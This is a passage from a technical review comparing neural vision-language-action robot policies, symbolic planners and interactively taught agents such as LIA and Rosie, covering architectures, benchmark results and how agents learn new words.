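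*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of the same kind. An image encoder divides the camera picture into patches and computes a vector for each one. A small network called a projector converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then processes the picture and the instruction as one sequence and outputs seven action tokens u₁ to u₇. The policy is therefore a product of seven ordinary next-token probabilities:

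π(a | o, ℓ) = p(u₁ | o, ℓ) × p(u₂ | u₁, o, ℓ) × … × p(u₇ | u₁, …, u₆, o, ℓ)

Each token stands for one of 256 bins. For each dimension of movement, the builders made the bins by dividing the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into equal intervals. If that range is −20 to +20 mm for sideways movement, each bin is about 0.16 mm wide, and a movement of 10 mm to the right falls into bin 192. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme movements from stretching the range and widening every bin. Llama 2's vocabulary had room for only 100 new tokens, so the builders overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.

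This method reuses language models almost unchanged, but it is slow. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card, and the largest version of RT-2 produces one to three. Folding laundry can require up to 50 actions a second.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reached that rate by generating actions in chunks. A chunk is a short sequence of future actions, here 50, that the network produces together. The paper added a smaller network, the action expert, to a backbone with 3 billion parameters. The largest robot in the data needs 18 numbers per action, so a chunk contains 900 numbers. The action expert produces them by flow matching, a technique also used to generate images.

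Training takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. The network v receives the mixture, the observation and the instruction, and outputs a direction. The loss is

L(θ) = E ‖v(A(τ), o, ℓ; θ) − (A − ε)‖²

where E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. In words, the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the straight line from the noise to the demonstrated chunk. (The paper prints the target as ε − A, but its rule for generating actions only works with the sign shown here.)

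Suppose one of the 900 numbers has a demonstrated value of 10, the noise is −2 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1, and the correct direction is 10 − (−2) = 12. If the network outputs 9, the squared error is (12 − 9)² = 9. To generate an action, the robot starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the network's current output. If the noise is −2 and every output is 12, the value rises by 1.2 at each step and ends at 10.

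The random starting point is useful because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators move the gripper past the left side of a cup and half past the right, a network trained to minimise squared error with a single path would average the two and steer the gripper into the cup. Flow matching can produce either path, depending on the starting noise.

Chunks also affect how quickly a robot can respond. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from the same company, Physical Intelligence. Robots running this model carry out 15 or 25 of the 50 actions in each chunk before switching to a newly computed one. On a robot that performs 50 actions a second, a changed instruction can therefore take up to half a second, plus computing time, to have any effect.

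Builders can combine these parts in different ways. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's action tokens with continuous outputs, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that the revised model also uses chunks. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most recent VLAs have a backbone of 2 to 4 billion parameters and an action component that uses either tokens or a method such as flow matching. π0.7 uses both, training its backbone on action tokens and its action expert by flow matching. Errors in the expert do not change the backbone's weights.

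π0.7 also accepts more than a command. Its prompt can include the current subtask, such as "pick up the peeler", a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and a requested speed and quality. During training, the quality score describes how well each demonstration went, so the model can learn from poor ones. When the robot is working, the prompt always asks for the top score and no mistakes.

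Ai and colleagues report that, in the company's own tests, this single model roughly matched versions they had specialised by reinforcement learning for jobs such as making espresso. It also followed sequences of instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Other VLAs from 2026 include Qwen-VLA, cited in *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), and Qwen-RobotManip, cited in *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026).

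The full π0.7 system can use more than one network. A separate high-level model can write the subtasks in English, and an image generator can produce the target pictures. A person could inspect both, but a picture of an open fridge is not a precondition that a program can check. A single network still turns the subtasks into arm movements.

### Where the meaning of a word sits

In a CCG lexicon, *red* has its own entry, and the grounding classifier for *red* holds the examples that determine which colours count as red. A neural policy's embedding table looks similar. It has a row of numbers for each token, and anyone with access to the weights can look up the row for "red".

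But the row for "red" doesn't define which colours count as red. It affects the robot's behaviour only after later layers have combined it with the other words and the image, and those layers use the same weights for every word. In Misra and colleagues' agent, the network reduces the instruction to one averaged vector before choosing a block, so "red" no longer has its own vector. A transformer such as Llama 2 keeps a separate vector for each token, but every layer mixes in information from other tokens. The meaning of "red" is therefore spread across its row and much of the rest of the network.

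Suppose a user wants the robot to stop treating maroon blocks as red. With Appelgren and Lascarides' agent, the user could add a maroon block as an example of "not red" without changing the classifier for *blue*. In a VLA, no single number corresponds to the boundary between red and not red. More training might move that boundary, but would also change weights that the network uses for "orange" or "pick up". Researchers can trace some of what a network has learned, but the architecture has no entry for *red* that a user could edit.

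OpenVLA overwrites 256 entries in its vocabulary so that each stands for a known interval of movement. These entries have the clearest definitions in the vocabulary. A person can look up how far the arm will move for bin 192, but can't look up the reason for the movement.

A neural policy also has no equivalent of a failed parse. The formula π(a | o, ℓ) gives probabilities for actions whatever words ℓ contains, so a robot that has never encountered "granny smith" will still reach for something unless its builders add a way to detect the problem. Misra and colleagues found that their agent's average error rose from 3.49 block widths with no unknown words to 3.97 with one and 4.19 with two. The agent could output only moves and STOP, so it could not ask what a word meant.

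### One small network per word

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Deep compositional robotic planners that follow natural language commands*, built a system that gives each word its own entry, a small neural component, without using logical forms. Its vocabulary contains 35 words and phrases, including *grab*, *ball*, *orange* and *left of*.

An existing parser analyses the grammar of the command, and the system connects its components to match. In "pick up the orange ball from below the black triangle", *orange* connects to *ball* and *black* connects to *triangle*, with the verb at the top. The same words can describe different tasks depending on how they connect. When the command is to take a toy out of a box, a version of the system without these connections has trouble representing whether *black* describes the toy or the box.

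Each word's component receives the camera image and a greyscale picture, called an attention map, from every word directly below it. It multiplies the image by these maps to give some areas more weight than others, then produces its own map for the next word up. Finally, the verb's component outputs a suggested direction of movement and an estimate of whether the robot has completed the command.

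These outputs guide a conventional motion planner called RRT, which explores possible movements by growing a tree of positions towards randomly chosen points. The planner takes over when the components' outputs are uncertain. The success rate on short commands was 72% with the planner and 25% without it.

A person can check the connections to see whether the parser attached *black* to the right noun, and the maps to see where each component is focusing. Kuo and colleagues give two examples of failed commands. In one, the robot went to a circle instead of a cup, and the maps suggest that it confused the two. In the other, the maps highlighted the correct objects, but the robot positioned itself wrongly to pick up a triangle and then carried on as though it had succeeded. A person could not tell from the maps why that command failed. The maps also need careful reading because a component can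 communicate by darkening an object as well as by highlighting it.

The component for *below* is easy to find, but it contains weights rather than a definition. Kuo and colleagues trained all the components together because well-learned words can help the system learn new ones. They did not test whether someone could retrain *below* alone without affecting the other components. They report that the readable attention maps worked better than unrestricted vectors, probably because the components for words that had never occurred together in training could still use each other's maps.

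### Why builders choose this design

One reason to use a single neural network is to avoid writing a planning domain by hand. Kuo and colleagues also object that a robot cannot learn a concept that its planning language cannot express. They concede that symbolic systems could handle more complex tasks than theirs. The objection has weakened since 2020, because systems like Lorang and colleagues' learn predicates and actions from demonstrations.

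End-to-end learning still requires a lot of human work, mostly collecting and labelling data. π0's training data included about 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations covering 68 broadly defined tasks, some of it with labels for segments of about two seconds. Specialising the model for another task took 5 to more than 100 hours of further data. For π0.7, people also scored the quality of demonstrations and marked mistakes. But none of this work involves writing preconditions and effects.

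Pretraining on the web also gives a VLA a much larger vocabulary than its demonstrations contain. RT-2's demonstrations involved skills such as picking up cans and opening drawers, but the trained robot could also put an object on a particular number or icon, targets that no demonstration had included. When Brohan and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before acting, it could choose a rock as an improvised hammer. Ai and colleagues use requests like "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", for which a parser would need an entry or rule linking the phrase to a spoon.

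This flexibility applies more to words than to movements. Brohan and colleagues say that RT-2's physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data. Black and colleagues found that π0 followed instructions much better than a version without web pretraining, but that version was also about one-seventh the size, so the gap could come from pretraining, size or both.

Some skills are also hard to describe in symbols. Ai and colleagues say, for example, that it is difficult to put into language what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like. Similarly, "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle. People demonstrating laundry folding on a smaller robot had often tilted the gripper, but when Ai and colleagues moved π0.7 to a larger robot with no laundry data of its own, it gripped shirts from directly above without a programmer having to write a rule for the change.

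This is a strong argument for learning movements from data, but a weaker one against using symbols. A planner can treat "fold the shirt" as one action and leave the movement to a network, as Lorang and colleagues do with their simpler skills. To argue against symbolic planning, VLA builders also need to claim that choosing what to do next works better inside the network.

They often support that claim by pointing to the gains from more data. Ai and colleagues found that labelling and variety mattered as well as quantity. They trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry demonstrations, with and without labels for speed and quality. With labels, performance kept improving as they added data, even though the average quality of the data fell, but without labels, the extra data could make the model worse. In a separate test on unfamiliar tasks, removing the most varied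 20% of the robot data hurt performance much more than removing a random 20%. Ai and colleagues also admit that it is hard to know which tasks are new to a model with so much training data, so some of what looks like generalisation may come from similar examples that nobody noticed.

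## How often each approach succeeds, and at what cost

Both designs have been tested on SAIL, the collection of directions through virtual hallways that Mei and colleagues used. It contains 706 paragraphs, which other researchers later split into 3,237 sentences. For single sentences, the neural network ended in exactly the right position and orientation 69.98% of the time, compared with 65.28% for the best semantic parser. For whole paragraphs, the parser did better, reaching the right position for 35.44% of them compared with the network's 26.07%. Paragraphs average four or five sentences, and errors carry over from one sentence to the next. The leading parsers also used resources that the network did not, including a lexicon of logical forms. Some earlier systems had used the test map to decide when to stop training. When the network did the same, it scored 71.05% on single sentences and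 30.34% on paragraphs.

The single-sentence scores are a weak measure of understanding. Can and Yuret (2018) found in *A new dataset and model for learning to understand navigational instructions* that an agent that couldn't see the maze still chose the right actions for 64% of the sentences, almost as many as the best parser. About a third of the sentences are commands like "turn right", which need no perception, and more than half require at most one movement. The paragraphs are a harder test, and human followers completed only 69.64% of them. On ALFRED, a later benchmark of simulated household chores, systems with separate modules for language, mapping and planning overtook end-to-end networks.

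### Towers of Hanoi

Duggan and colleagues compared the two designs more directly in February 2026 by having both play Towers of Hanoi in a simulator. In their version, a robot arm has to move a tower of numbered blocks from the left side of a table to the right, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. Three blocks take at least seven moves, and four take at least 15.

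Two versions of π0 were fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations. Half of these were complete three-block games, and half started from other legal positions. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received the steps of a correct plan as short commands, such as picking up the blue block and then placing it in the middle area. It got each new command only after completing the last.

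The symbolic system, by Lorang and colleagues, learns its PDDL domain and neural controllers from demonstrations. It was trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a single block and none of a game being played. An added object detector let it work from the same two cameras as π0.

| | π0, one command | π0, correct plan | Symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
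| Success, three blocks | 34.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Success, four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Demonstrations | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Fine-tuning π0 took 68.5 MJ, about 80 times as much energy as training the symbolic system, but that is only 19 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few dollars. The day and a half it took would matter more to someone trying to teach a robot. During play, the symbolic system ran without a graphics card and drew 19 watts, compared with about 115 for π0. Because π0 finished only a third of its three-block games, it used about 23 kJ per completed game, while the symbolic system used about 0.9 kJ.

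These totals leave out π0's pretraining, which took far more resources but can serve many tasks. Duggan and colleagues also don't say whether the 34 minutes include training the object detector.

### Why π0 lost

The success rates for single moves explain much of the gap on three blocks. If moves succeed independently, π0's 87% success rate per move gives it a 38% chance (0.87⁷) of completing all seven, and it completed 34% of its games. The symbolic system's 99% rate gives it a 93% chance (0.99⁷), and it completed 95%.

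This calculation is rough because the failures were not independent. Many of π0's games ended within the first four of 14 steps (each move is two steps, a pick and a place), and most of those that got further reached the end. But it shows how a modest difference in handling blocks can become a large one over a game, even if both systems choose the right order of moves. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements.

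The symbolic system's advantage in single moves may have little to do with logic. Its controllers receive the positions of the relevant objects relative to the gripper, whereas π0 has to infer them from images. Duggan and colleagues did not give π0 these positions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of symbols from that of simpler input.

The version of π0 that received a correct plan completed no games. Duggan and colleagues checked that the plans were valid and used commands from the training data. In the four-block game, the first block belongs in the middle area, but the model tried to carry it to the right, as in the three-block game. It completed this step only when it happened to drop the block while passing over the middle. Inaccurate movement can't fully explain that failure, because the arm was heading for the wrong place. This is a serious fault in a taught agent, because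 the person gave the right instruction and it made no difference.

It is also odd that this version did worse on single moves than the version with one vague command, because π0's developers had found that step-by-step commands helped. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations for each short command were too varied for precise movement, while the other version partly memorised the whole game. The fine-tuning software may also have contributed, because by default it applied a conversion meant for absolute positions to data that already consisted of relative movements. Duggan and colleagues kept the default and report that switching the conversion off did not change the overall pattern.

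The four-block game gives better evidence for symbolic planning. With a success rate of 87% per move, π0 should have completed about 12% of these games if it had chosen the right moves, but it completed none and appeared to repeat its three-block routine. The symbolic system had a description of its actions, so its planner could work out a solution to a game that nobody had demonstrated. It succeeded 78% of the time, somewhat below the 86% expected from its success rate on single moves.

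A language model can supply some of this planning. Duggan and colleagues showed three vision-language models pictures of the start and the goal and asked each for a plan. GPT-5 (2025) wrote an optimal plan in 42 of 50 cases (84%) and an invalid one in the rest. The other two, both small open models, never wrote a valid plan.

The symbolic system received its starting state and goal in formal terms, while π0 received English, so these results don't measure how well the symbolic system understands language. Its 95% success rate applies to an agent whose parser has already produced the right goal, and a real parser would add errors. The symbolic system's training demonstrations also had labels showing which moves were feasible, which π0 lacked, so some of the game's rules could have reached the solver through those labels.

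The task also suits a planner unusually well, because Towers of Hanoi has a few known objects and exact rules. Both systems ran in simulation, without the irregularities of a real arm, and three of the four researchers had helped build the symbolic system. Even so, the symbolic system needed far fewer demonstrations than π0 and handled a longer game, which is a real advantage for someone who has to provide the demonstrations.

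### Folding, socks and a robot that moved

Neural policies have also learned tasks that are hard to describe in symbols, such as folding laundry. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5, a successor to π0, scored 92.5% for folding a shirt in the workspace where researchers had fine-tuned it. Physical Intelligence, which developed both models, says that one of its policies learned to turn a sock inside out from about eight hours of data. The company did not attempt to hang up an inside-out dress shirt because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

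Kwon and colleagues then moved the robot's base, and π0.5 failed all 30 attempts to fold the shirt, never completing more than one step. Picking up and placing objects had worked 95% of the time before the move. Afterwards it worked in at least 9 of 10 trials when the object was still within the range of the training data and in at most 2 of 10 otherwise, and all the failures were missed grasps.

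π0.5 often failed to follow unfamiliar instructions, even in familiar scenes. Kwon and colleagues tested it in simulation on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks not included in its fine-tuning. It succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 93.1% on the tasks it had trained on. One annotator classified the instructions it failed. For half of them, the model had misinterpreted a spatial description. When asked for "the middle bowl", for instance, it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row. It chose the wrong object in some other way for another 22%, reached the right target but moved too far or not far enough for a further 22%, and abandoned the second part of a two-part task for 7%.

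A logical form could state that *middle* refers to the row, but the agent would still need a grounding that finds the row on the table.

Other tests in new places have gone better, including the developer's own tests of π0.7. Penn PAL Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* reports that the lab was "largely impressed" after testing a version of π0 in a workspace new to the model, on tasks such as folding a newspaper. A robot's success in a new home probably depends heavily on which parts of the home resemble its training data.

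### GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy

Some researchers now skip robot training and let a general-purpose language model control a robot's arms. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot.

At each turn, Astra receives images from three cameras, the positions of both arms and a text record of what has happened so far. It replies with target positions for the grippers, and conventional software computes the joint movements. Astra can take up to 100 turns per attempt. The system has no lexicon or planning domain, so it is closer to a neural policy than to a symbolic planner, although Astra attaches a note in English to each movement.

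Astra averaged a 22.48% success rate over 2,100 attempts, higher than all 40 robot policies on the public ranking, all of which were trained on robot data. π0.5 averaged 6.91%. The table compares Astra with the two trained policies ranked directly below it.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
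| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

The differences on individual tasks are larger still. Astra stacked blocks according to a written instruction in 40% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for the best trained policy. But Astra never inserted tubes into a rack successfully, which the best trained policy did in 59.3% of attempts. In a tile game, Astra completed none of its 50 attempts, while G0.5 completed 90% of its attempts. Yet Zhang and colleagues show an episode of this game in which Astra picks out the correct tile. Astra often seems to choose the right action but fail to carry it out because it lifts an object to the wrong height or approaches from a bad angle.

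Folding clothes is an exception to the general weakness in physical skill. Astra scored 76.4 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit, and the best of the four leading trained policies scored 57.5. Simulated clothes may be easier to fold than real ones.

Astra's ranking is somewhat inflated because it received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark awards partial credit, which the trained policies did not. However, the way it controls the arms may have held it back, because it can specify only one target at a time and receives no depth measurements. Its success does not extend to language models in general, since GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time with the same software.

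Zhang and colleagues also showed Astra one successful example of each task, recorded with the objects in a different arrangement. On a matched set of 340 attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and arm positions, and to 12.9% when it was a description in words. They could not determine why, but Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new arrangement. People teaching by demonstration therefore cannot assume that a single example will help.

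### General models on real arms

Zhang and colleagues began testing Astra on real robots but stopped after it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept records of, only one was a full success. These trials are too few and too selective to give a reliable success rate, but they show that a high rank in a simulator does not guarantee safe behaviour.

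Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, completed a set of real-world tests with nine general models on six RoboDojo tasks. They limited how far an arm could move in one action and allowed 40 actions per trial. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest mean score, 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost as high. These scores include credit for partial progress, even if the robot later undoes it, so they are not comparable with the success rates from the simulator. GPT-6 Astra graded the trials from video.

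Most of the models could identify the next step but ran out of actions. Five of the nine stacked a set of bowls in at least 70% of their trials. Standing bottles upright was much harder, partly because the bottles were far from the robot's base. In 180 trials, the models stood up a single bottle six times. Even some of the stronger models closed the gripper on nothing in about a third of their grasps.

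The time and money required are high for everyday use. The fastest configuration, a version of Astra, took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 per completed subtask (one stage of a task, such as putting one object into a safe). Gemini 3.8 Flash cost only $0.38 but took more than four minutes. By comparison, π0 took about 14 seconds for a single move in the Hanoi simulator on a consumer graphics card.

Costs and scores are both changing quickly. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That is a short period, and the score can double only once more before it reaches the maximum. Direct control may not be the best way to use these models. Leet and colleagues cite a test by Jia and others in which Astra could also write and run its own control programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, but runs were slow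 and expensive.

### Which tasks favour which approach

RoboDojo's public ranking contains only pretrained policies, so it provides no evidence of how a symbolic planner would do on the same tasks. The case for planners relies more on Towers of Hanoi, where the rules are explicit, the detector recognizes every object, and tasks can be longer than any in the demonstrations. Amazon's rule about labels on packages with batteries would fit this description if the robot could identify which packages contain batteries.

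A neural policy can succeed at a task with exact rules. On RoboDojo's tic-tac-toe task, one trained policy succeeded in 58.7% of its attempts. Duggan and colleagues found π0's clearest weakness when they changed the number of blocks, which changed the sequence of moves it had to produce.

Trained neural policies have the best results where the movement is the hard part, as in inserting a tube, and where the robot's surroundings resemble its training data. They lead on such tasks partly because none of these experiments tested a planner on the same tasks. General models like Astra do best when the hard part is working out what the instruction means. Semantic parsers are designed for that problem, but none of these tests included one, so the most important comparison for a taught agent is still missing.

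## Teaching a new word or command

A taught agent is defined by its ability to learn things its builders never supplied, which a success rate on fixed tasks doesn't measure. In the simplest case, the agent doesn't know a key word in a command such as "forward this to Charlie" or "pick up the granny smith", and the user is willing to explain it. An agent with a lexicon can store the explanation as a new entry. An end-to-end policy has no lexicon, so the explanation has to go into its weights, its prompt or a separate memory.

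### From "forward to charlie" to "forward to bob"

*Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) describes the first version of LIA, which handled email. It started with 45 executable functions, such as sending an email, and a CCG parser with over 300 lexicon entries and 150 training examples. When the parser can't interpret a command, it outputs the logical form *unknownCommand*, which starts a lesson when executed. LIA asks the user what it should do first, then what it should do next, until the user types "end".

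LIA carries out each step during the lesson, so the user finds out immediately if a step fails. In a sample dialogue, a user first tries to set the recipient, and LIA replies that no draft exists and offers to create one.

Suppose the user teaches "forward to charlie" in five steps. LIA joins them into one logical form, shown here in simplified notation:

ℓ = do(create email; subject ← current subject; body ← current body; recipient ← email(charlie); send)

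If LIA stored ℓ under the whole phrase, it could only repeat the command for Charlie. It generalises with an algorithm called lexicon induction:

1. Parse every span of words in the command with the current lexicon, and keep the 100 best logical forms for each span.
2. Mark each span that has a logical form that also occurs inside ℓ. Here "charlie" parses to the constant *charlie*, which occurs in the fourth step. If one marked span lies inside another, keep only the longer one.
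3. Take a set of marked spans that don't overlap, and replace their logical forms in ℓ with variables. Do this for every such set.
4. Pair each result with every remaining word in the command, except for very common words like "to", and add the pairs to the lexicon.
5. Add the command and ℓ to the training examples, and retrain the parser.

This produces the following entry:

forward | S/InstanceName | λx.do(create email; subject ← current subject; body ← current body; recipient ← email(x); send)

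InstanceName is the category for a named thing, such as a contact. The parser can skip "to", so "forward to bob" now runs the same five steps with *bob* in place of *charlie*. The user must already have created a contact for Bob, or LIA has no address to use.

The algorithm generalises only over things that appear in both the command and the steps. If the user had taught "pass it on" with the same five steps, no span would match *charlie*, and every email would go to Charlie. The set in step 3 can be empty, so LIA can learn a command without arguments. In the sample dialogue, the user teaches it that "go" means moving to the next email and reading it.

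Lessons can build on each other. One user taught LIA "forward" and then used it as a step in "forward to charlie", which LIA extended to other contacts. Another kept typing "read" instead of "read email" and eventually taught LIA to accept the shorter version.

### What 123 people taught LIA

Azaria and colleagues recruited 123 people online. After 13 training tasks, participants had to carry out the requests in 12 emails, such as forwarding a message or telling someone that a colleague was on his way. No task required them to teach LIA anything, but 46 of the 50 people who finished taught it new commands and reused them. The average was 2.3 commands per person.

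Only 41% of participants finished the tasks. Many of the others left within a few minutes, which may have had more to do with the study being online than with LIA. But 28.5% of all participants spent longer on the tasks than the fastest finisher without completing them.

LIA could not parse 15.4% of the 12,654 commands in the study, and another 5.4% parsed but caused an error when executed. For the finishers, these figures were 9.9% and 4.9%. None of these figures include commands that LIA carried out in a way the user didn't intend, which Azaria and colleagues mention but did not count. For example, several people typed "set a as b" to give *a* the value of *b*, and LIA changed *b* instead.

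Azaria and colleagues' main result is that teaching saved finishers an estimated 39.4% of their time. They had to estimate the saving because no group worked without the teaching feature. They multiplied the number of steps that taught commands had carried out, an average of 52 per finisher, by the average time per command, 14 seconds. They then divided the result, about 12 minutes, by the 30.5 minutes that finishers took. But the same estimate implies that finishers would have taken 42.5 minutes without taught commands, and the saving is about 28% of that. The estimate also ignores the time spent typing the taught commands, so the true saving was probably smaller.

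Programming experience had little effect on how much people gained from teaching (correlation of 0.1). The six participants with no programming knowledge saved an average of 43 steps.

This version of LIA learned sequences of steps but not conditions, which are harder for people to state clearly. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019) found that users often described conditions with vague or ambiguous concepts. Its agent, PUMICE, asks about each unclear concept in turn, and the user can answer in words or by demonstrating in a phone app. Ten people tried it in a laboratory study, so the evidence that it is usable is limited.

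### Rosie's questions about unknown words

LIA works with emails, which have named fields, so it never has to link a word to a camera image. Rosie, a robot from Laird's group, moves foam blocks around a table and asks different questions depending on what kind of word it doesn't know. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* describes how the 2012 version of Rosie learned each kind.

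If the user mentions an "orange" object, Rosie asks whether *orange* is a colour, a size or a shape. It then links the word to a new internal symbol and uses each object the user calls orange as a training example. The symbol allows two words to share a meaning, or one word to have two meanings. Rosie has no expectations about particular words, so a user could teach it that "red" is a shape.

To learn a preposition, Rosie compares the positions of two objects along three axes. From "the square is left of the circle", it might record that the square has a lower x-value and that the objects line up on the other two axes. If the square in a second example is lower on the y-axis and the square in a third is higher, Rosie drops the y-axis condition. It also records the distances between objects, which matter for a word like "near".

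To learn a verb such as "store", Rosie asks what the goal is and then how to reach it. If the lesson contains other unknown words, Rosie asks about those first and then returns to the verb. Afterwards, it replays the lesson internally, using its models of what each action does, to work out which steps contributed to the goal. The experimenters added unnecessary steps to some lessons, and Rosie still carried out all the test commands correctly.

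LIA is at a disadvantage because it learns "forward" as a procedure without learning the goal. Laird and colleagues point out that an agent with only a procedure has trouble when the task changes slightly. After an interruption, it also can't tell whether a different action would work, because it doesn't know what each step is for. This matters less for LIA because email is predictable enough.

| Kind of word | Average examples needed | Accuracy |
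|---|---|---|
| Four colours | 1 per colour | 100% |
| Two sizes | 1.5 per size | 100% |
| Four shapes | 12.9 per shape | 96% |
| Six prepositions | 3.2 per preposition | 94% |
| Five verb commands | 1.3 per command | 100% |

These averages come from three runs. The experimenters used only 12 objects each for colour, size and shape and showed them repeatedly, so those scores partly measure memory. The verb tests used new combinations of objects and places. Two examples of "move" with "to the right of" were enough for all 64 possible combinations.

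Rosie needs so few examples partly because its designers had already decided what it should measure. It couldn't learn "rattling", for instance, because it had no measurement for sound. Later versions can also learn words from definitions. When a user teaches Rosie Sudoku and mentions an "empty" square, it asks what the word means, and the user can answer, "If a square does not contain a value, then it is empty."

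### What the rest of the sentence reveals

An agent can work out part of an unknown word's logical form before asking anything, because the words around it allow only certain categories. For example, suppose "teal" is unknown in "put the red block on the teal block". The word "the" takes an N on its right, and "block" is an N, so "teal" can take "block" and return another N. This gives "teal" the category N/N, the same as "red". The agent can then write the entry λf.λx.teal(x) ∧ f(x), in which *teal* is a new predicate that applies to one object.

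The number of objects that a predicate applies to is its arity. The same reasoning gives the arity of other words:

| Phrase | Category of the unknown word | New predicate |
|---|---|---|
| the **teal** block | N/N | teal(x) |
| the block **behind** the cup | (N\N)/NP | behind(x, y) |
| **store** the block | S/NP | store(x) |
| **stack** the block on the cup | (S/PP)/NP | stack(x, y) |

Rosie does something similar with a conventional grammar and dictionary. From "store the orange triangle", it creates a new action with one argument and links that argument to the verb's direct object. Storing also involves a place, but the sentence doesn't include one, so Rosie has to learn from the user's description of the goal that the place is the pantry.

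Sentence structure reveals little about what a new word means, and it can even suggest the wrong logical template. For example, "fake" can replace "teal" in "teal apple", but a fake apple isn't an apple, so *fake(x) ∧ apple(x)* would be wrong.

Words the agent already knows can help it learn what a new word means. *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Interaction* (Wang, 2017), by contrast, describes SHRDLURN, a block game in which the computer starts with no vocabulary. The player types an instruction in any language and then picks the intended action from a ranked list.

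In one of Wang's examples, the computer has learned "remove red" and "add cyan", and the player now types "remove cyan". An ordinary parser gives a probability of 0.3 to each of the two actions it has seen before and 0.2 each to removing cyan and adding red. But a player who wanted to remove red blocks would probably have typed "remove red" again. The computer can take this into account by modelling how a speaker chooses an utterance x for an action z:

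S(x | z) ∝ p(z | x)

L(z | x) ∝ S(x | z)

Here p(z | x) is the parser's probability, S is the speaker's choice and L is the computer's revised interpretation. This is the simplest version, in which all actions and utterances are equally likely beforehand. The two familiar actions fall to a probability of 0.18 each, and the two new ones rise to 0.32 each. The computer still can't distinguish removing cyan from adding red, but it no longer favours actions that the player can already describe another way. Children make a similar assumption when they apply a new name to an object they can't yet name.

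The method works best with consistent speakers. It raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.8% for the ten most successful players, but only from 33.3% to 33.8% for all 100. Learning the meanings of parts of an instruction mattered more. Across all players, a version that memorised whole instructions reached 17.6% accuracy, about half that of a version that matched parts of an instruction to parts of a logical form.

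### A vocabulary built by many users

In SHRDLURN, every player had to start from nothing. Voxelurn, a later system in which people build structures from coloured cubes, starts with a small programming language and lets all its users extend it. According to *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (2017), a user can tell the computer that one phrase means another, and later users can build on that definition. The first users have to learn the programming language, but later ones can rely more on phrases that others have taught.

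Wang reports that users built 240 structures in three days. They began with only the programming language, but 85.9% of the last 10,000 instructions used language that users had added. Some of this added language differed from standard English because people had adapted to the computer as well.

*Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018) describes a similar system for robots. Participants who could use other people's definitions gave an average of 51 commands in the added language and 54 in the original one. Many didn't realise they were using commands that other people had defined. Unlike in the LIA study, people needed some programming experience to benefit, perhaps because they were defining complex robot tasks rather than short sequences of email steps.

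Sharing commands also spreads mistakes. Azaria and colleagues planned a shared version of LIA and noted that someone would have to decide which commands to pass on, since some might be personal, confusing or malicious.

*Neural Abstructions* (2021) calls Voxelurn's approach "very brittle" because users can't describe the variation within a category. A user can define a particular kind of house, for example, but can't explain which features may differ from one house to the next.

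### Part names and rules

Words for things often come with rules about those things. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an agent that learns both the words and the rules while it assembles toy trucks. It starts without concepts for trucks or their parts. If the teacher asks for a dump truck, the agent says that it doesn't know what that is. The teacher can then demonstrate the whole assembly or, if the agent already knows about trucks, say that a dump truck is a truck with a dumper.

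If the agent can't recognise a dumper, it asks whether there is one on the table, and the teacher points to it. The agent stores the part's image features as an example and trains a small yes-or-no classifier for *dumper*. The network that computes the features doesn't change.

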